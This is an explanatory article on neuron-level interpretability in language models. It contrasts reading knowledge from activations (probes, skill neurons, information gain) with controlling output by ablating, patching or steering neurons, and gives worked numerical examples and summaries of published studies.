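# Reading knowledge from neurons and controlling output with them in language models

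## What does it mean to read a neuron or to control a model with it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It contains tens or hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, whenever the model processes text. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work on the inside, use these values in two ways. In a *readout*, they record an activation and infer from it what the model represents, such as that the text is about France or that a film review is hostile. In *control*, they overwrite the activation while the model runs and see whether the prediction changes. A neuron can work well for one and badly for the other, so it matters whether an experiment on "knowledge neurons" or "skill neurons" measured readout or control.

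Researchers also distinguish reading from control when they study larger patterns of activity. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which works with activations across many neurons at once, divides its subject into Reading and Control. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats them as successive steps, in which one locates and extracts a representation and then modifies it to steer the model. Because of how the model is built, one has to check whether a single neuron that can be read can also be used to steer the model, even though the order of these steps suggests that it can.

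### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each token position has one vector, the *residual stream*, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer computes something from the stream ("reads" from it) and adds the result back ("writes" to it). The stream does no processing, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

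The layers come in two alternating types. Attention layers move information from the residual stream at one token position to the stream at another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which many papers call feed-forward layers, work on each position separately. An MLP block expands the stream's vector into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the stream's width. After the last layer, the output layer compares the stream with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

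Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next word from the residual stream at "is". The word "France" comes one position earlier, so attention has to move information about it to "is" before anything computed there can depend on it.

### What a neuron adds

A *neuron* here means one coordinate of the hidden layer of an MLP block, just before the projection back to the residual stream. Usage varies, and *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for one dimension of the output of an attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer.

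The hidden layer's coordinates are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which ties the computation to those particular axes. The residual stream's coordinates have no such standing because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this matters in practice. They looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and the sets were about a hundred times smaller when they counted hidden activations than when they counted coordinates of the MLP block's output.

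Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} a_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector the block reads, $d_m$ is the number of neurons, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is its *write vector*. In the older design the activation is $a_i(x) = f(x \cdot k_i)$, where $k_i$ holds the neuron's input weights and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets the formula as a memory in which $k_i$ is a key that matches certain inputs and $w_i$ is the value the block retrieves when the key matches. Recent work such as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still starts from this decomposition.

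The activation changes with every input, while the write vector stays fixed once training ends. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what this means for the output. Let $e_t$ be the output layer's vector for token $t$. If nothing later in the model interferes, neuron $i$ adds

$$a_i(x)\,(e_t \cdot w_i)$$

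to the logit of $t$. The factor $e_t \cdot w_i$ is the same on every prompt, and it ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the neuron favours each token. The factor $a_i(x)$ sets the size of the push on this prompt. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the neuron multiplies the probability of $t$, before normalisation, by $\exp(a_i(x)\, e_t \cdot w_i)$. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so some 36,000 of these additions go into the stream at every token. Only a few of them carry much weight.

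A neuron's input weights determine what makes it fire, and its output weights, stored in a separate matrix, determine what it then adds. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the example of a neuron that responds to "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". The architecture doesn't require what a neuron responds to and what it writes to be even that closely related.

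*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) reports a test on trained models that keeps all the input weights of one MLP block but shuffles the write vectors among its neurons. For the same incoming stream, every activation in the block is unchanged, so an observer can infer just as much from the activations as before, yet the block now adds something different to the stream. A record of activations alone therefore cannot establish what a neuron does to the output. Training does link the two sets of weights, though. In transformers with 405 million parameters that Oh and colleagues trained themselves, 83.2% of neurons had a write vector that pointed against the direction that excites them, compared with half before training. Experiments are needed to determine how much a neuron's activation indicates about its effect.

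Newer models, among them the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, complicate the picture slightly. Their MLP blocks are *gated*: as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) set out in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, each neuron has two vectors of input weights, and its activation is the product of two terms,

$$a_i(x) = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is again a nonlinear function. The sum over neurons stays as before. But the activation can now be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its write vector. Gerstner and Schütze add that flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $w_i$ together changes nothing in the model's behaviour. A negative activation therefore has no meaning of its own ("the concept is absent", for example) until one looks at the weights.

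### One neuron, two uses

A *readout*, or indicator, uses a model's activations to tell what the model represents, without changing its computation. *Control* means setting activations to chosen values to change the output. The *effect* of a neuron is the change in an output measure when the neuron's activation changes in a stated way. This effect depends on both the measure and the change chosen.

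Suppose a neuron in the last MLP block of a model has an activation of 3.0 at the word "is" in "The capital of France is", 0.5 at the same word in "The capital of Italy is", and 0.2 on average over ordinary text. To read the neuron, an observer collects many prompts about capitals and finds that its activation exceeds 2 almost always when the country is France and hardly ever otherwise. A value of 3.0 is then good evidence that the prompt concerns France. It could equally be evidence that the model is about to produce "Paris", and the recordings can't distinguish the two because they occur together on these prompts.

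An experimenter who wants to control the output has to consider the neuron's write vector. Suppose that each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit of "Paris" and subtracts 0.1 from the logit of "Rome", which widens the gap between them by 0.3. Suppose also that "Paris" leads "Rome" by 5 points in the undisturbed run. The calculation below ignores the rescaling that real models apply before the output layer.

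| What the experimenter does | Activation | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 5.00 |
| Replaces the activation by zero | 0 | 4.10 |
| Replaces it by its average | 0.2 | 4.16 |
| Copies it from the prompt about Italy | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| Raises it | 10 | 7.10 |

The model answers "Paris" in every row. To make it answer "Rome", the experimenter would have to push the activation below about −13.7, far from any value the neuron takes on real text. So this neuron indicates France very well but is a weak way to control the answer. One could just as easily construct a neuron whose activation hardly varies from prompt to prompt, and so indicates nothing, but whose write vector lines up closely with "Paris". If the first neuron were in an earlier layer, its effect would also be harder to calculate, because later blocks respond to the change and, as Oh and colleagues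 note, can cancel a neuron's direct contribution to the logits.

### Probes, margins and interventions

The standard tool for readout is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a wave of work between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether probes could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Later work used the trained probe's weights to identify individual neurons. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), probing experiments can indicate which information a representation encodes, or which information a classifier can easily extract from it. Researchers must choose the property in advance, so a probe for "France" won't find a neuron for a property nobody labeled. When the input is a single neuron, the probe is usually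 just a threshold on that neuron's activation.

Researchers use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), to score a detector without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one of the five models that Kadir and colleagues studied, a detector built on a whole attention head scored 1.000, while the single dimension with the largest measured effect scored 0.665. When they tested their single-dimension detectors on data from an independent source, three of the five scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked negatives above positives more often than not.

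A common measure of effects is the *logit margin*, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a named alternative. The right-hand column of the table above is a logit margin. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) call this measure the logit difference and use "Paris" against "Rome" for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". They recommend it over probability, partly because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. Probability also flattens out near certainty. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates in the invented example, setting the activation to zero would cut the margin by almost a fifth but lower the probability of "Paris" only from 99.3% to 98.4%.

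*Ablation* replaces an activation with zero, its mean over a dataset, or its value on another input (resampling). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer resampling to either, because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal working range.

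*Patching* copies in the activation from a chosen source input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", inserts some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any shift comes from that difference. A patching result always depends on how the two prompts differ. If the source were an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would instead locate activations that carry the prompt's language. Inserting an activation from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer, while inserting the original activation into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer.

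Kadir and colleagues apply a readout measure and a control measure to the same neuron activation. The readout measure is information gain, or how much knowing the activation's approximate size reduces uncertainty about the type of prompt. The control measure is how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token drops when they set the activation to zero. They observe that the two measures can rank neurons differently because the formula for information gain doesn't include the model's output probabilities.

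### What "knowledge" stands for

In this research, "knowledge" refers to several things. Some studies look at single facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. A *knowledge neuron* is a neuron with a high attribution score for one such fact. The score estimates the neuron's effect from gradients or weights. Each fact comes with an answer token, which is the obvious thing to predict or change.

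Other studies are about skills, such as translating or judging the sentiment of a review. A *skill neuron* is one whose activation predicts the correct label of a task across many prompts. It may carry no information about any particular fact.

Much of the probing literature is about properties of the input, like part of speech or sentence length. A model may represent the length of a sentence without ever needing to state it. A probe can then detect the length, but it is unclear what change in the output would count as control.

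Some cases fit none of these neatly. Kadir and colleagues set the task of copying a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt, which requires no facts about the world. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, the state, and could change the final answer by steering them. Evidence about one target does not automatically apply to another. For example, a neuron that reliably indicates a mention of France may play no part in recalling its capital.

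### "Knowledge indicators"

The complaint that researchers have focused on reading neurons and neglected controlling models with them comes from work on skill neurons. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) reviewed earlier studies that had found neurons for sentiment classification, style transfer and translation, and wrote that these studies focus on "activations as knowledge indicators, overlooking neuron gradients' potential to represent ...". A neuron's gradient here is the slope relating a change in its activation to the change in a target token's probability. They argue that neglecting gradients limits attempts to adjust a model neuron by neuron, which requires what they call *controllability*, the ability to adjust output probabilities precisely by modifying activations.

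Zhao and colleagues' experiments cover two of the senses of "knowledge". They measured slopes on prompts about single facts with one-token answers, then tested whether the slopes could represent skills on 22 multiple-choice language tasks.

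## How is knowledge read from neuron activations?

Most work on skill neurons builds on a method from *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022). They studied RoBERTa-base, a transformer with 110 million parameters that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. They asked whether an input's correct label, for example that a film review is positive, could be inferred from the activation of a single neuron.

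### The skill-neuron method

Wang and colleagues first adapted the model to each task by prompt tuning. This technique puts trainable vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the input and adjusts them, while the model's weights stay frozen, until the model fills the blank with the right label word, such as "Positive". They used 127 soft prompts and recorded each neuron's activation at those positions, not at the words of the review. For one neuron and one soft prompt $p$, the method has four steps.

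1. Average the activation over the training inputs. This gives the baseline, $a_{\text{bsl}}(p) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{train}}} a(p,x)$.
2. Use the baseline as a threshold. If $a(p,x) > a_{\text{bsl}}(p)$, the neuron "predicts" the positive label for input $x$, and otherwise the negative one.
3. Compute the share of correct predictions on separate development data, $\mathrm{Acc}(p)$. A neuron that is reliably low on positive reviews is as informative as one that is reliably high, so the score is $\max(\mathrm{Acc}(p),\,1-\mathrm{Acc}(p))$.
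4. Keep the score at the best of the 127 soft prompts, average it over five separate runs of prompt tuning, and rank all neurons by the result. The neurons at the top are the skill neurons.

For tasks with three labels, they split the task into two yes-or-no questions, found the best neuron for each, and trained a small classifier on the two activations. The table gives the accuracies in percent. Its last column shows the results of the same search in a network with random weights.

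| Task | Prompt-tuned model | Top skill neuron(s) | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 52.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 58.0 |
| Tweet sentiment, three labels | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.3 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), three labels | 76.8 | 74.7 | 32.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 54.3 |
| AG News, two topics | 98.8 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
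| DBpedia, two topics | 99.7 | 99.8 | 60.9 |

On the five tasks with two labels, one neuron's accuracy was within half a point of the whole model's. RoBERTa-base has 36,864 neurons, and reading each at 127 positions gives almost 4.7 million candidates, so some would look predictive by luck. The same search on a random network measures how much accuracy luck and accidental structure can produce, and the result was far below 92%. The evidence is weaker for the tweets, where the skill neurons scored less than eight points above the random network's 48.3%. That baseline is higher than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels, probably because the labels are not equally common.

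Prompt tuning helped to expose these neurons but probably did not create them. On SST-2, the best neuron in the real model scored 78.1% with untrained, random soft prompts and 83.3% with a prompt written by a person. Earlier methods, which took the average or maximum activation over the input words, found hardly any highly predictive neurons. A neuron can therefore look uninformative because researchers read it at the wrong position.

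Wang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons' activations only reflected the label word the model was about to output. They replaced the label words with random ones and ranked the neurons again. The rankings for different label words had an average correlation of 0.87, so they depended little on which word the model had to output.

### Disturbing the skill neurons

The same study also tested whether the predictive neurons affect the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with the most predictive. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster than when they added noise to neurons in random order. Accuracy on the tweets also fell more when they added noise to the neurons that best predicted film-review sentiment than when they added it to the neurons for unrelated tasks.

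This is good evidence that the model relies on the highly predictive neurons as a group. It doesn't show what any single neuron does, because Wang and colleagues judged that disturbing each one separately would take too much computation. Noise can also only make an answer worse, so to show control in the stronger sense, an experimenter would have to set the activation high and see the model call a hostile review positive.

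Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the experiment on RoBERTa-base and on T5-base, a model of a different design, and set activations to zero instead of adding noise. In both models, zeroing the top 1 to 15% of neurons reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random ones. Even 1% of RoBERTa-base is about 370 neurons. They also tested inputs altered slightly to fool language models. RoBERTa classified only 45.3% of the altered film reviews correctly, worse than guessing, yet predictions read from its most predictive neurons were more accurate than the model's own answers. One explanation they offer is that the model doesn't rely on those activations when it answers.

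Since then, the method has spread to newer models that generate text. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. It replaced the yes-or-no label with any number attached to an example and ranked neurons by how strongly their activations correlate with that number. When the number was the model's loss on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, the selected neuron's ten lowest activations all came from multiplications where the last digit alone is enough to identify the right option, a shortcut nobody had labelled in advance. The correlations were not always strong. On a test of grammatical shortcuts, the tenth-best neuron had a correlation of about 0.43, so its activation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the label. The study did not intervene on the neurons.

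### Information gain, with a worked example

A threshold works only if a neuron is high for one label and low for the other. Information gain drops that assumption. The version that Kadir and colleagues use sorts a neuron's activations into eight bins with equal numbers of inputs and computes

$$IG = H(Y) - \sum_b P(B=b)\,H(Y \mid B=b)$$

where $Y$ is the label, $B$ is the bin, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two labels with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the entropy is $-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. It is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. The gain is the average drop in this uncertainty.

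Take an invented neuron, eight reviews and four bins. Suppose that the baseline from the training data is 1.2.

| Activation | True label | Prediction at threshold 1.2 | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | negative | negative | 1 |
| 0.3 | negative | negative | 1 |
| 0.6 | negative | negative | 2 |
| 0.9 | positive | negative (wrong) | 2 |
| 1.4 | positive | positive | 3 |
| 1.7 | negative | positive (wrong) | 3 |
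| 2.2 | positive | positive | 4 |
| 2.8 | positive | positive | 4 |

The threshold gets six of the eight right, an accuracy of 75%. The AUROC is higher, at 0.875, because 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a positive and a negative review are in the right order. For the information gain, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, since half of the reviews are positive. Bins 1 and 4 leave no uncertainty, while bins 2 and 3 each contain one review of either kind and leave 1 bit. Each bin holds a quarter of the reviews, so

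$$IG = 1 - \left(\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 0\right) = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

A second neuron might take middling values on every positive review and extreme values, either low or high, on every negative one. Its threshold accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance, but its information gain would be a full bit, so someone who looked only at accuracy would discard it.

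The score also depends on the number of bins. With eight bins for eight reviews, each bin would hold one review, so every neuron would score a perfect 1 bit, even one whose activation is pure noise. This is a much smaller problem for Kadir and colleagues, who had 200 calibration inputs per condition.

### Probes over many neurons

A probe can combine neurons that are each only slightly informative. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the positive label as

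$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ contains one learned weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers can also feed in other quantities, such as the gradients in Zhao et al.'s *Neuron Empirical Gradient*.

If any of these readouts scores well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the label for inputs of that kind. That is enough to build a detector, but it doesn't show that later layers use the information. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, the property might still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at another point in the model.

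### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A large enough probe can learn a task from almost any input that keeps the words distinguishable. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, to tag every word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

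A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could memorise random tags nearly as well as it could learn real ones, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units cut control accuracy to 80.6% but real accuracy only to 97.2%. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) than by accuracy alone. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

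*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A representation that clearly marks which word it stands for makes the control task easier for any probe, so part of the control score is due to the representation. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. A probe that succeeds only by being very complex then gets a worse score.

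Researchers still use control tasks, and in recent work they choose the random labels to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a state copied from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model solve the task directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

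A single neuron with a fixed threshold can hardly memorise anything, but a search over millions of candidates could find one that performs well by chance. This is why the random-network column in the skill-neuron table is so important.

### Labels that follow the wording

A control task with random labels doesn't help if the real labels correlate with particular words. Suppose most positive reviews in a dataset contain "great". A neuron that responds to "great" will then predict sentiment well, even on new reviews from the same source. Wang and colleagues checked for this by listing the words most closely related to their top SST-2 neuron. The words, which included "starters", "village" and "mafia", did not convey sentiment, which is evidence against the neuron being a simple keyword detector.

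A more systematic check is to train a second classifier on the text alone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes predicted how demanding a question is on a standard educational scale with about 90% accuracy. Classifiers trained only on shallow features of the wording did substantially worse but still beat chance, so the labels were partly predictable from vocabulary. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a text classifier based on fragments of three to five characters, along with a probe trained on shuffled labels. A weak text classifier can miss cues in the wording that the probe may still be using.

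Removing the cue from the inputs is better. For probes of moral judgement, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes pairs of sentences that share a morally loaded verb, so that only the context determines which one is acceptable. The probes scored 0.20 to 0.28 above what the vocabulary allowed, and they reached 0.85 on sentence constructions they had not seen in training. The shared verb rules out the possibility that the probes were telling the sentences apart by the verb, which no amount of extra data from an ordinary corpus would have done.

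### Many sets of neurons can predict equally well

Even an accurate reading does not identify which neurons hold a piece of knowledge, because models store the same information in several places. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) demonstrated this for directions in the residual stream, which are combinations of many coordinates. The experiments used small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one transformer, a probe on the first layer read the nesting depth perfectly. After Jiang deleted the direction the probe had used, a new probe trained on what remained was also perfect. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, model and random seed, the score after the first deletion was within 0.02 of the original.

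Jiang explains this with the example of a model that stores the label $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$. A probe may happen to use the first copy. If researchers erase that copy, a new probe can read the second just as accurately.

Similarly, when two neurons track sentiment almost equally well, a small difference in the sample of reviews decides which one ranks first. Zhao and colleagues also found, using gradient-based probes, that different sets of neurons can represent the same skill. A published list of skill neurons is therefore one of many adequate selections, and a neuron's absence from it is weak evidence that the neuron carries no information.

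### Turning a reading into a measurement

A different sample of inputs could yield a different list, so readers need to know how much a reading would change if it were repeated. Wilam (2026) argues in *Calibrated concept profiles* that neuron readings usually lack this information, as well as a unit and a stated population of inputs. Wilam's proposed remedy uses Python code, for which a program can generate any number of inputs.

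To read the `for` loop, Wilam generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains loops, with variable names, nesting and surrounding code drawn at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files. In set B, the word "for" appears in some other role, for example inside a comment or a string. Set C is ordinary code and supplies each neuron's usual mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$ at the same kind of position. The profile then has one entry per neuron,

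$$\text{profile}_i = \operatorname{mean}_A(z_i) - \operatorname{mean}_B(z_i), \qquad z_i = \frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

An entry of 2 means the neuron's response to a loop is higher than its response to the bare word by twice its ordinary spread. Wilam generates sets A and B twice, with different surroundings, and uses the distance between the two profiles as the unit of noise. It then runs nine checks, two of which are pass-or-fail tests against profiles that arise by chance.

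Wilam applied this method to 188 Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 neurons. Drawing new prompts from the same population hardly changed the profiles, which had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means the same direction. In the 31 constructs that allowed the test, the real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of profiles computed with shuffled A and B labels. But changing the mix of prompts moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, and only 4 of the 188 constructs stayed within one unit, so a profile measured on one population of prompts can't simply be applied to another.

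The profiles also distinguish cases that probes cannot. Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for a construct its carriers. The carriers for `for` in a loop and for `for` in a comprehension (a compact way of building a list) overlap by only about a quarter, compared with 5% by chance and 87% for two draws of the same construct. A linear probe separated set A from set B with a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first saved stage of training and 0.999 at the end. Nearly every score was at or near the maximum, so the probe's accuracy was no use for ranking the constructs or tracking them through training.

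These results all come from one model and one programming language, and the method can examine only constructs that someone has named beforehand. For eight compound statements, including `for`, sets A and B also differed in the surrounding constructs, so the profiles of those statements partly reflect these other constructs.

Wilam tested whether the carriers affect the output, using 16 constructs whose grammar fixes the next token at some position. Zeroing the carriers raised the model's loss at that position by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing an equally large random set of neurons, which is equivalent to multiplying the correct token's probability by about two thirds. The effect exceeded the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs and reached 5.95 nats for `try`. Each intervention zeroed 7,373 neurons at once, so the test did not measure any single carrier's contribution.

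## How is a neuron's effect on the output measured?

Wilam's test zeroed thousands of neurons at once. For a single neuron, researchers can begin with a calculation that requires no intervention. Since neuron $i$ adds $a_i(x)\,(e_t\cdot w_i)$ to the logit of token $t$, its *direct effect* on the margin between a correct token $c$ and an alternative $r$ is

$$D_i(x) = a_i(x)\; w_i\cdot(e_c - e_r)$$

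For the neuron in the invented example about the capital of France, this is 3.0 × 0.3 = 0.9.

The subtraction matters because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2024), illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to them raises the first token's probability from 3% to 20%. Adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 also raises it to 20%, even though the first logit rises by twice as much. A neuron can therefore raise one logit substantially without changing the probabilities, if it raises all the others by the same amount.

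### What the direct effect leaves out

Before the output layer, models such as Llama divide the stream by its root mean square $s$ and multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. To express the direct effect in the model's actual logits, we absorb these constants into $e_c$ and $e_r$ and divide by $s$. This treats $s$ as fixed, although removing the neuron would change it slightly and so scale every margin by the same factor.

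A more serious omission is whatever later layers do with the neuron's output. A neuron in an early layer may write nothing that favours "Paris" and still matter, because it activates another neuron that does. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that favour the answer directly *value neurons*, and neurons that help to activate them *query neurons*. They score a query neuron $q$ by the inner product of what it adds to the stream and the value neuron's input weights $k_v$:

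$$Q = a_q\,(w_q\cdot k_v)$$

Suppose the France neuron is the value neuron, and an earlier neuron has an activation of 4 and a write vector with $w_q\cdot k_v = 0.5$. The earlier neuron then supplies 2 of the France neuron's 3 points of input. If the nonlinear function only replaces negative numbers with zero, zeroing the earlier neuron lowers the France neuron's activation from 3.0 to 1.0, and the margin falls by 0.6. This drop can occur even if the earlier neuron's direct effect is zero.

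The inner product ignores the nonlinear function, so it can overstate the influence. With $w_q\cdot k_v = 1$ the score would double to 4, but the France neuron's activation could fall by only 3, to zero. The inner product also covers only one step of the route. In GPT2-large and Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found that MLP query neurons in early and middle layers mainly activate units in the middle and later attention layers, which mainly activate the MLP value neurons. All the neurons they found to contribute directly to the answer were in deep layers, so ranking neurons by direct effect mostly misses the early ones.

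### Replacing the activation

An experimenter measures direct and indirect effects together by changing the neuron's activation and letting the rest of the model run. The result depends on the replacement value. For a neuron in the last MLP block, again ignoring the rescaling, replacing $a$ with $b$ lowers the margin by $(a-b)\,w_i\cdot(e_c-e_r)$. The table applies this formula to three invented neurons that each have an activation of 3.0 on "The capital of France is" and add 0.3 to the margin per unit of activation.

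| The neuron responds to | Activation on the Italy prompt | Average activation | Fall in margin: zero | Fall in margin: mean | Fall in margin: patch from Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Any question about a capital | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Everything (always on) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation measures a neuron's whole contribution, so it doesn't distinguish these neurons. Mean ablation measures only the effect of how far the activation on this prompt is from its average, so the always-on neuron, which acts like a constant term in the model, shows almost no effect. Patching from the Italy prompt isolates the part that depends on the country. To claim that a neuron helps the model recall France's capital in particular, a researcher needs the patching result, because an always-on neuron would also pass the zero-ablation test.

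In the last block, the margin changes in proportion to the activation, so resampling from random inputs gives the same result on average as mean ablation. In earlier layers the two can differ, because later layers respond nonlinearly to each replacement. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) set the activations of their selected neurons to zero in one test and doubled them in another. For a single neuron in the last block, doubling raises the margin by exactly as much as zeroing lowers it, so doubling adds information only where the response is nonlinear.

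Ablating a neuron removes the information it supplied, but the replacement value may also cause damage unrelated to the neuron's role by pushing the model into a state it never encounters in normal use. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), suggest that each neuron has a default value, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that replacing the activation with this value should add the least noise. They approximate this value with the neuron's most common activation and call the method peak ablation. They ablate coordinates inside attention heads instead of MLP neurons.

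In a test on Mistral 7B, the intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. Replacing the activations of a random half of its attention neurons lowered accuracy to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation, 48.0% with zero ablation, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampling. Every method removed the original activations of half the attention neurons, so the differences in accuracy between methods come from the replacement values.

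This seems to contradict Heimersheim and Nanda, who prefer resampling because it tends to keep a model closer to its normal working range. But Pochinkov and colleagues drew replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or freely generated text, and they note that earlier work resampled within a fixed prompt template. Substituting an activation from an unrelated text removes the right information and adds wrong information. The ranking of the other methods also varied. In RoBERTa with 90% of the attention neurons replaced, accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation. For a single neuron the noise should be much smaller, and the choice of method matters mainly for the reason in the table above.

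### Estimating the effect with gradients

Llama2-7B has 352,256 MLP neurons. Ablating them one by one takes as many runs of the model for a single token position in a single prompt, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output measure $M$ changes as the activation changes, and one backward pass through the model yields the gradients of all neurons together. If the response is roughly a straight line, then

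$$M(a) - M(b) \approx (a-b)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

With $b=0$ this is *activation times gradient*, an estimate of zero ablation. With $b$ taken from another prompt, it estimates patching.

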